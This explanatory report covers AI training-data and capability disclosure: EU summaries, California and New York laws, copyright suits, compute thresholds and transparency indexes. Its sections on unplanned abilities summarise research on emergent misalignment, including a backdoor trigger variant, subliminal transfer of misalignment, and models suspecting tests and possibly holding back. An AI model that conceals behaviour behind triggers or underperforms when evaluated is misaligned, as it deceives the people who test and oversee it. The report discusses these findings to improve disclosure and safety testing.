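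The number of summaries thought to be missing more than doubled over the same months, partly because developers kept releasing models. The figure is preliminary, and some of those models may not need their own summary, because a developer can use one document for several models if the answers are identical and the document says which models it covers. The Lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, and could not tell whether OpenAI meant Luna's summary to cover all three. Other summaries may exist that nobody has found. The Lab found several only by accident, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

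### How the Lab grades them

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method, which splits the form into 242 small questions, such as whether the developer gave its name and whether it gave a contact address. Each answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and the score is multiplied by a weight for the question's importance. Each question belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade, which measures whether people could act on what they read. The final grades average the scores across eight parts of the document.

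A developer can get a low grade without having broken the law, because the assessors chose the weights themselves and count optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who volunteer more. One person scored each of the first five summaries and a second checked the scores, which is a weaker check than having two people score separately. "Correctness" is one of the qualities graded, but an assessor without access to the data can only judge whether the answers look right.

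The method can also make a summary look more informative than it is, because it skips questions that don't apply. Bria, which makes image generators, reported training its Bria 3.2 model only on commercially licensed images. The EU form requires very little information about licensed data, so Bria had few fields to fill in. Its summary got an A for usefulness, since raised to A+, even though a photographer couldn't tell from it whose pictures Bria had licensed.

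Even so, the differences between developers are too large to put down to the scoring. Of the 64 summaries graded by December, 11 got a B+ or better for usefulness and 27 got a D+ or worse. At the top, the French company Pleias has A+ for both qualities. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got that same D+ for usefulness. DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ for both, and Microsoft's Phi-4 is last with a D and an F. (In its Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about its public data with the statement that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".)

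Having more data to describe doesn't excuse large companies' least informative answers. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had listed the domains it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, without saying which of its many dated versions they had used. No summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits. Reddit, for example, had sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped users' comments, and a list of top domains would have shown whether Reddit was among them.

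The form is partly to blame for this. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares eleven entries and finds that Google ticked the same size range for Gemini 3 Pro's text data as was ticked for SmolLM3, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. The questions about sources were more informative, since Meta, OpenAI and xAI had used all six kinds of source compared and some open developers had used only one or two, but Google answered only three of the six. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the Commission significantly weakened Open Future's proposal by accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures, and that large developers were not meeting even the weaker standard.

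### What the novelist learns

Suppose the novelist reads two of these summaries. The first, which received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, covers Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative. The second is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both models fall in the top size range for text.

| Field | Apertus | GPT-6 Astra | What the novelist can do |
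|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Yes, with full marks for detail | Yes; names only "text from Common Crawl" | Search the Apertus datasets for her sentences. For GPT-6 Astra, she can't tell which version of the archive to search |
| Licensed data | No | Neither "yes" nor "no", but a third box marked "Other" | Rule out a deal between her publisher and Apertus. She can't rule one out for OpenAI |
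| Private data from third parties | No | Yes, from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | Nothing, for GPT-6 Astra |
| Scraped data | No crawler of its own | Yes, by GPTBot; kinds of website, but no domains | Block GPTBot from her own website in future |
| User data | No | "No" for the model, "yes" for other products | Opt out of having her own chats used |
| Synthetic data | No | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Look up the summaries for those models, which are about as vague |

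The novelist can't get a direct answer to her question from Apertus either. But she can get the datasets, so she can find the answer herself or ask someone with more computing power to do it. A description of public data almost automatically gives her what Shen and colleagues call membership access.

OpenAI's summary lists "document-hosting and sharing services" among the most relevant sources it crawled. People often upload books to such sites without permission, so hers may have been collected there. With a list of domains, she could have seen which of these sites OpenAI crawled. OpenAI says that its crawler obeys websites' instructions to stay away and doesn't bypass paywalls, and that it filtered out some sites known for persistent piracy. These measures protect the copy of a chapter on her own website better than they protect a copy of the whole book uploaded by a stranger.

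Two other answers need explaining. The first is that OpenAI ticks "no" for training on interactions with the model but "yes" for interactions with its other products, which it says include ChatGPT. Presumably it ticked "no" because nobody had talked to GPT-6 Astra itself before its release, but someone who stopped at that box would conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on chats. The second is the period for scraped data, which begins in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. OpenAI says in its California filing that it began collecting data in about 2018. Older archives from outside sources might explain the gap, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

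The summary gives a little information about where abilities come from. OpenAI reports using specialised models to generate examples for reasoning and coding, among other things, and paying experienced professionals to create data that represents real office work. This is more than OpenAI told California, but the summary gives no amounts and does not name the outside companies whose models OpenAI used.

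Pleias can be more open still. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues describe Common Corpus, a dataset of about two trillion tokens, all of it out of copyright or under open licences. Pleias' *SYNTH* introduces the open, synthetic dataset on which the company trained its two A+ models, using less than 200 billion tokens. The novelist could download it, but since other models wrote its text, she might still want to know what those models were trained on.

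The best summaries of training data come mostly from developers with nothing embarrassing in their data. These developers' models are also generally the least likely to compete with writers for readers.

### A precise summary is evidence

One of the Commission's stated aims for the EU summary is to help copyright owners enforce their rights, which often means suing. Developers therefore have to write a document that helps copyright owners sue them.

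Meta's disclosure of its training data was used against it in court. Its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed the training datasets in a table. One was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In July, three authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta and quoted the paper. Less than two weeks later, Meta published its Llama 2 paper, which named no datasets. The suit is unlikely to have caused the change so quickly, but the legal risk was already clear because other authors had sued OpenAI in June. In 2025, after two years in court, Meta won a ruling that its training was fair use, based on the limited evidence the plaintiffs had brought.

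The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. They could start from Anthropic's acknowledgement that it had trained on the Pile, an open collection that contained Books3. Only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records, did it emerge that Anthropic had also downloaded far larger collections, totaling more than seven million pirated copies, from two other shadow libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. None of its model cards or system cards had mentioned them.

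In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning print copies Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. American law normally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work, depending on how deliberate the copying was. For the roughly 480,000 books that qualified, the total could have been between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

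Authors could then look up their titles in a public list on the settlement's website. For a novelist, this was far more useful than anything either law has produced. But it came from a lawsuit, and the list showed whether Anthropic had downloaded a pirated copy of her book, not whether a particular Claude model had learned from it.

Anthropic's California filing, published months later, mentions neither the pirated libraries nor the scanning project. Johnston thinks AB 2013 required Anthropic to disclose both. That is probably right for the scanned books, if Anthropic trained any of its released models on them. It is less certain for the pirated ones, because the law covers the data used to train a system, and Anthropic had kept many books it might never have used for training.

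A summary that followed the EU's rules might also have left out Books3. At around 125,000 tokens a book, the 200,000 books in Books3 come to 25 billion tokens. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the 3% rule would require it to name only datasets larger than 300 billion tokens, twelve times the size of Books3. A dataset made up only of pirated books would need about 2.4 million of them to pass that threshold.

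Developers have a financial incentive to be vague even where the law is clear. A developer with revenue of $10 billion, like the one in the test case, could be fined at most 3% of that in Europe, or $300 million. If naming a pirated collection raised its chance of having to pay a $1.5 billion settlement by 20 percentage points, the expected cost of naming it would also be $300 million. The developer would break even by being honest only if it were certain to receive the maximum fine for being vague, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. The 20 points are a guess, but a modest one, since authors need a plausible claim before a court will order discovery, and a named dataset helps considerably to support one.

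Developers with clean data, by contrast, have an incentive to disclose where it came from. Bria has good reason to advertise that it licensed its images, because businesses will pay to avoid a lawsuit. If customers assumed the worst about every vague summary, other developers would have to disclose more too. Most don't seem to, perhaps because nearly all the leading models have equally poor summaries and customers have no better alternative.

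### The reasons developers give

Developers mostly cite trade secrets when they explain why their summaries are so short, and rarely mention lawsuits. Companies spend heavily on choosing, mixing and cleaning data, and Goodwin calls the result the "secret recipe" of a model. According to Popular AI, xAI argues in its court papers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

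The argument for secrecy has some force, because a rival that learned the exact proportions of code, mathematics and conversation in a leading model's training data could save months of expensive trials. But the Commission accepted this and left both the proportions and the methods of selecting data out of its form. The argument is much less convincing for the names of websites, since rivals crawl the same web and would already know most of the biggest domains. A source that nobody else had thought of would be a real secret, though the developer might have to reveal it only if it was large.

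Developers also often can't be sure of the copyright status of what they collected, because a web page may carry text that its owner had no right to publish. Goodwin attributes some of the vagueness about intellectual property to this uncertainty. It explains why a developer would say that any single page "may be protected by copyright", but not why it would say so of the whole collection, because no developer that has crawled the open web can seriously doubt that some of what it took is under copyright.

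Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told a legislative panel that California shouldn't require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. He pointed to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders, including a contract with the Associated Press. Such contracts suit a news agency with lawyers and a large archive, but a novelist with three books has less to bargain with. She also can't tell what a licence would be worth without knowing what OpenAI already has.

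### The AI Office's first requests

Whether the European summaries improve depends mainly on the AI Office. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to fine. Developers of the most capable models also had to answer questions about their extra duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the Office, so he is in a good position to know the date.

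No results were public by early December, and the AI Accountability Lab still described the Office as investigating the summaries. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, completed more than a week after the requests went out, repeated the faults the Lab had listed in August.

Some of those faults would be easy to fix. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes that the Office host every summary on one central website and replace some of the free-text fields with structured questions, which would make it harder for developers to give irrelevant answers. These changes would help the journalists and researchers who compare summaries for the public, but they wouldn't change what copyright lawyers tell developers to write in the field for domain names.

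A fine might get developers to disclose more, and the domain list is an obvious place to start enforcement. People could argue at length about whether a description is "sufficiently detailed", but the form requires domain names, such as "example.com". OpenAI's answer contains none, which an official can confirm without examining any training data.

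## What developers can say about capabilities they did not plan

A complete list of web domains would help the novelist look for her book, but no one could have learned from it that the model in the test case could break into computers. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU form covers abilities that the developer didn't intend. People usually call such abilities "emergent", a word with at least three meanings.

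### Three meanings of "emergent"

An ability is *unpredictable* if nobody could have forecast it from the performance of smaller models. It is *untrained* if the developer did not deliberately teach it, and *unnoticed* if the developer did not know at release that the model had it.

An ability can be untrained, unnoticed or unpredictable without being the other two. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, but noticed the skill before release. In the test case, the skill went unnoticed, though anyone who had read about Mythos Preview could have predicted it.

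Researchers have argued mostly about whether unplanned capabilities are unpredictable. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply at that size.

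Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) answered that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model completes each with probability *p*, and it gets credit only if all ten succeed. Its chance of success is *p* to the tenth power:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

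A model's skill at each step of a task improves gradually, while its results on the whole task go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement at arithmetic looked smooth instead of sudden. They also found that more than 92% of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

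This is a good reason for developers to report partial progress. A break-in is also a chain of steps, and a developer that counted only completed break-ins would see a success rate of 11% and might not expect 90% from its next model. But the jump in completed break-ins still matters to victims, because they lose nothing until the last step works.

Later work supports parts of both positions. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and smoother scoring did not remove the jump. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This method predicts only a fairly short way ahead, and it only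 works for tasks that somebody has thought of.

Reinforcement learning makes capabilities even harder to predict. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

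For disclosure, the most important question is whether the developer noticed the ability. If an attacker uses a model to take down a hospital's network, the harm is the same whether or not researchers could have forecast the attack from smaller models. An ability that nobody could have predicted two years ahead may still be easy to find in an afternoon once the model exists. Whether a developer notices it depends largely on how thoroughly the developer searches, which is within its control.

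Knowing whether the developer trained the ability deliberately also helps people predict what other models can do. If hacking skill comes from a particular set of exercises, people need to worry about models trained on those exercises, but if it comes with general coding skill, they should expect it from every model that codes equally well. Calling an ability "untrained" can be misleading, though, because a developer could train a model on thousands of security fixes and truthfully say that it never trained the model to attack anything.

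### Whether the data could have warned anyone

Two experiments from 2025 show how little a description of the data may reveal about what a model will learn from it.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. They had not expected this result, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

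The comparison models are the most useful part for disclosure. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. A summary of the assistant's answers would be identical for the harmful and harmless versions of the flawed-code data. Even an expert who read all 6,000 examples and spotted the flaws would probably have predicted bad code, not hostility towards humans.

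In another version, the model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger word. Someone testing it without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

The effect was weaker in the open models that Betley and colleagues tried, and the 20% rate comes from questions selected to show it. A developer that tests its model in a wide range of conversations after every round of fine-tuning would have a good chance of catching the ordinary version. It would learn of the problem from those tests rather than from describing the data.

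Cloud and colleagues (2025) went further and removed every visible sign of a trait from the data. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Lists from a teacher with no instruction about owls had no such effect. They call the transfer of the trait *subliminal learning*.

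It also worked for misalignment, a more worrying trait. This time, training on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

Subliminal learning mostly failed when the teacher and student started from different base models. It apparently works because imitating a closely related model, on almost any material, pulls the student's parameters towards the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this mathematically. They also demonstrated the effect in a small image model, which learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits without training on any picture of a digit. Nobody has shown that a skill as complicated as hacking can pass through lists of numbers,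 and the experiments trained students on one teacher's output alone, not on a mixture.

Shen and colleagues rank full access to a dataset as the highest level of disclosure. For the owl numbers, that access would be almost no help, because a reader could examine every list and see only numbers. The only useful fact is which model wrote them, and a developer can disclose that in one line.

### Naming the earlier model

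So the statement "We used synthetic data" is close to useless, even though it satisfies AB 2013. A better answer would give the exact name and version of each earlier model that generated a substantial share of the examples, how large that share was, which training stage used the examples, and whether the earlier model and the new one started from the same base.

Public records of which models were trained on another model's outputs would work like the parts records behind a car recall. A manufacturer can recall every car with a faulty brake only if it recorded which cars got that brake. If researchers discover that an earlier model had a hidden fault, the records would show which developers trained on its outputs and should test their own models for the same fault, and those developers' customers would know to ask about it.

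The EU form requires developers to name only models that are on the market, which leaves out their own unreleased models. Those names would often be the most informative, because a developer's unreleased model is often the most likely to share a base with the new one, and subliminal learning works best between models that share a base.

A developer loses little by disclosing that it trained a model on outputs from its own earlier models. It may lose more by naming a competitor's model, because several large developers forbid customers to use outputs to build rival models, and the disclosure could amount to admitting a breach of those terms. Some developers can therefore be expected to evade the question, though this risk is not a good reason to excuse them.

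### What a useful statement contains

Since data descriptions are such poor predictors, a statement about unplanned abilities has to rest mainly on tests of the finished model. It should cover at least the following:

- *What the developer tested, and what it didn't.* "We found no dangerous abilities" can mean that the developer looked and found none, or that it never looked.
- *How hard it tried.* Elicitation is the effort made in testing to bring out all that a model can do. Suppose a model breaks into a network on 2% of attempts. One attempt will almost certainly fail, but at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed 87% of the time, and criminals can make a hundred attempts. So the statement should give the number of attempts, the tools, and whether the developer fine-tuned the model for the task or switched off its safeguards.
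- *How uncertain the result is.* If a model fails all of 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.
- *Whether the model seemed to suspect a test.* A model that suspects one may behave better than usual, or do less than it can.
- *What people have found since release*, with dates.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested has become a serious problem for the results that developers publish. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

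A careful model might well wonder whether an odd request is a test without acting on that suspicion. Testers would like to check this by comparing runs where the model suspected a test with runs where it didn't, but if it suspected one 96% of the time, only 40 of 1,000 runs would be in the second group. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test could still be about 7%.

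The percentage also depends on what the model writes down or what testers can detect inside it, so a low figure doesn't prove that the model wasn't holding back. Developers should still publish it, next to the result it affects. It casts much more doubt on reassuring results than on worrying ones, because a model that does badly on a hacking test may have been holding back, whereas one that breaks into the network can obviously do it.

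### Anthropic's statement on Mythos Preview

The best-known real example is Anthropic's April 2026 post on the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues. The post covers testing and elicitation very well. It describes the isolated environment in which the model worked and the short prompt it was given, and compares the results with those of earlier models. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A security team could read this and decide to install updates faster.

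It is much weaker on where the ability came from. Anthropic credits general training but reports no experiment to support that. It could have said whether the model had practised finding or repairing security flaws during reinforcement learning, whether the company had searched the training data for attack material, and how confident it was in its explanation. Any of these details would have helped outsiders judge whether competitors' coding models were about to develop the same skill.

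Still, Anthropic was right to focus on what the model could do, because defenders needed to know that in April and could learn the reason later.

### The statement the test case called for

The developer in the test case had run no attack tests. Suppose that its new model and the earlier one shared a base. On the day of release it could have published this without doing any further work:

> We did not set out to include material on computer attacks, but public code usually contains some, and we have not searched the training data for it. Our earlier model, Version 3, wrote 40% of the fine-tuning examples, and both models started from the same base. We have not tested whether either model can attack computer systems. Other models that write software this well can, so people who run computer systems should assume that this one can too.

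That is an embarrassing paragraph to publish, which is part of its value. A manager who had to sign it would probably ask how long the missing test would take. With a week or two of work, the last two sentences could become something like this (the figures are invented):

> We turned off the model's safeguards, gave it the tools a skilled attacker would use, and had it attempt each of 20 practice networks 50 times. It took control of 7 networks and got at least halfway into another 8. Better tools would probably raise both numbers. In 30% of runs, it mentioned that it might be in a test. When we repeated the fine-tuning without Version 3's examples, the new model still took control of 6 networks, so most of the ability probably came from elsewhere, though we do not know where.

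A developer with those results should tell the people who defend computer systems before it tells everyone else, and perhaps delay the release. Its public statement can leave out which flaws the model exploited. The developer should then add a dated entry to the statement when outsiders find something new, since a statement that was accurate in March could be badly misleading by May.

### What developers have to publish

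No current law requires either paragraph. California's SB 53 comes closest. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers that release such a model, or a substantially changed version of one, must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as its intended uses, languages and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework for assessing and managing those risks.

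New York's RAISE Act will impose largely the same requirements from January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models send a full report on each model to the AI Office. They publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove commercially sensitive details.

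| Part of a useful statement | SB 53 and RAISE | Public summary under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer tested, and the results | Yes, in summary, for catastrophic risks and large developers | Yes, at a high level |
| How hard it tried to bring out the ability | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| Suspicion of tests | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| Which earlier models wrote training data | No | No |
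| What people found after release | Only with a new or substantially changed version | In summary, when the developer updates its report |

The full European report, which goes to officials rather than the public, is considerably better. It covers how the developer trained the model, and the Code tells developers to guard against weak elicitation and models that deceive their testers.

SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is a ten-thousandth of annual revenue for the developer in the test case.

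California's advisers had hoped for more disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed data acquisition first among the subjects on which the public lacks information, followed by safety practices, testing before release and effects after it. SB 53 followed the report closely on safety practices and testing but left data to AB 2013. The last section describes the results.

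SB 53's supporters see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. It is still undecided how detailed the frameworks should be. On this view, the thin public reports are a starting point, and the state can ask for details about elicitation and model ancestry later. That seems a fair defence of a law in its first year, though developers are also getting used to publishing thin reports.

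### Models that stay inside the company

Developers never release many of the models that shape their public ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of disclosures for models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, evaluating other models and generating training data. The authors observe that SB 53 and the EU Code both touch on internal use but do not specify what developers should disclose about it or make public. Their April 2026 proposal has four headings:

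- *capabilities*, including how the internal model is related to public ones, and a few benchmark scores;
- *usage*, including which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- *safety measures*, including how the developer has tried to defeat them and how the model does on tests of whether it recognises an evaluation;
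- *governance*, including who has access and which uses the company forbids.

The question about family relationships between models matters most for provenance. Charnock and colleagues cite the subliminal learning experiments on this question because knowing which models influence later ones makes it easier to trace abilities and behaviour from one generation to the next.

They acknowledge that disclosure carries risks. The name of a new internal model could reveal a training run months before the model's release, and news that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same. They therefore propose telling regulators and auditors first, publishing family relationships between models after a short delay, and giving the public only high-level summaries of sensitive matters. For benchmarks, they suggest an update with every major internal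 model or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

The delay is sensible, but the summaries could easily become uninformative. One of their examples of an acceptable public description is that a model helps "to generate synthetic data", which reveals hardly more than disclosures under AB 2013 already do. Once the new model is on sale, the existence of the old one is no longer much of a secret, so it would be better to publish the old model's name and roughly what share of the data it generated.

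Anthropic has begun to disclose some information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how the company divides its computing power. These would show how quickly AI is taking over its own development, but not which models were used to train others.

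Outside assessors can see more than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing, as they rarely do with company documents.

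### Who has to publish at all

SB 53's duties depend on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models released that year fell below it, including some that set new records, according to a statement by co-founder Kaplan quoted in Radar Digital. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter there noted that the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

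SB 53 counts computation in roughly the same way, adding later training to the original run. So Anthropic seems to have had no duty under SB 53 to publish a transparency report for most of its 2026 models. It chose to publish system cards of 200 pages or more. Another company with equally efficient methods could lawfully publish only its AB 2013 summary in California.

Outsiders could not have known this. Developers usually keep their training computation secret, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said people generally overestimated Anthropic's. Anyone relying on public estimates might have assumed that the law covered models it didn't. Whether a model is over the threshold is arguably the first fact about its provenance that a developer should have to publish.

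Distillation weakens the threshold further. SB 53 counts the computation used to train a model that a developer later modifies, but does not address the computation used to train a model that only wrote the training examples. In the test case, the earlier model might have taken ten times as much computation as the new one. The new model could gain much of the earlier model's skill and still fall outside the law.

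The alternative that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure. That is also the level at which the EU presumes that a model belongs to its most capable class. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient. (He also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. California's emergency office had said only that the attack fell below the threshold for an incident report, which is a separate test.)

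Lowering the threshold would give regulators more models to oversee. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, warned that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. By Kaplan's figures, however, raising the thresholds would exclude some of the most capable models.

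As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross any fixed compute threshold. Training methods also improve, so models just below the threshold become more capable every year. If developers could reach the same ability with a third of the computation each year, a skill that took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 after two years. Anthropic's new threshold would then miss capable models as often as the old one did.

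One response is to define the models a rule covers by what they can do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) does this and sets no fixed threshold for computation. But a developer must then test a model to find out whether the rule applies, which rewards developers that skip testing or put little effort into it. By contrast, a developer can estimate computation before training starts.

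*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using computation only to pick out models for a closer look, and using evaluations to decide what happens next. That still seems right, but the initial selection needs a second criterion. A simple one would cover any model from a large developer that matches an already covered model on standard tests. Developers already run those tests for marketing. Bommasani and colleagues, who called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", advised lawmakers to provide for replacing the measure as well as changing the number.

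### Whether federal law overrides the states

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53, the RAISE Act or AB 2013. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

Several drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

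A federal power to block a model could protect people from the coding model better than a transparency report would. But officials can base a block on confidential evidence, and the public might then learn less than it does under the state laws. The final wording would determine which disclosures survive. The European rules would still apply to models sold in Europe.

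## How good model documentation is and how it is gamed

Developers choose most of what they publish about their models. Researchers have counted what model documentation contains and found large gaps. A few well-recorded cases also show how a developer can mislead readers without saying anything false.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of how much AI developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses.) The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators for its flagship model, with one point for each indicator on which the company has published enough information. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself,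 including its tests; and 36 cover its use after release. All points count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing a change log as for publishing the size of its training data.

The Index team asks each company to fill in a report. In 2025, it used public documents to write reports for six companies that didn't submit their own. Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, according to Wan and colleagues. The companies then saw their scores and could dispute them.

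| Edition | Companies | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 14 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, and Midjourney and xAI tied at 14. On average, companies met only 15% of the indicators on the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subjects, and eight of the thirteen met none. They did little better on how people use their models (25%), computing power (26%), their models' impact (29%) and how they acquired their data (31%). They scored best on safeguards for customers to apply (75%), and did nearly as well on release procedures and rules of use (both 69%).

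IBM met all 34 indicators on what went into its model. Mistral and Midjourney met none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI met at most three each. Wan and colleagues conclude that how open a company is depends largely on its own choices. IBM shows that a commercial developer can publish this information. But IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, and it sells the model to businesses that want reassurance about the data. OpenAI would probably help its competitors more by publishing the same details.

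### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the Index also changed. The team kept only nine indicators the same, altered 36 and added 55. Some indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point with a description as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for after pretraining.

The team also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged about 22. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. That fall of about 6 points is roughly a third of the headline fall, and some of it may come from the stricter questions. Some companies' scores changed much more than the average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

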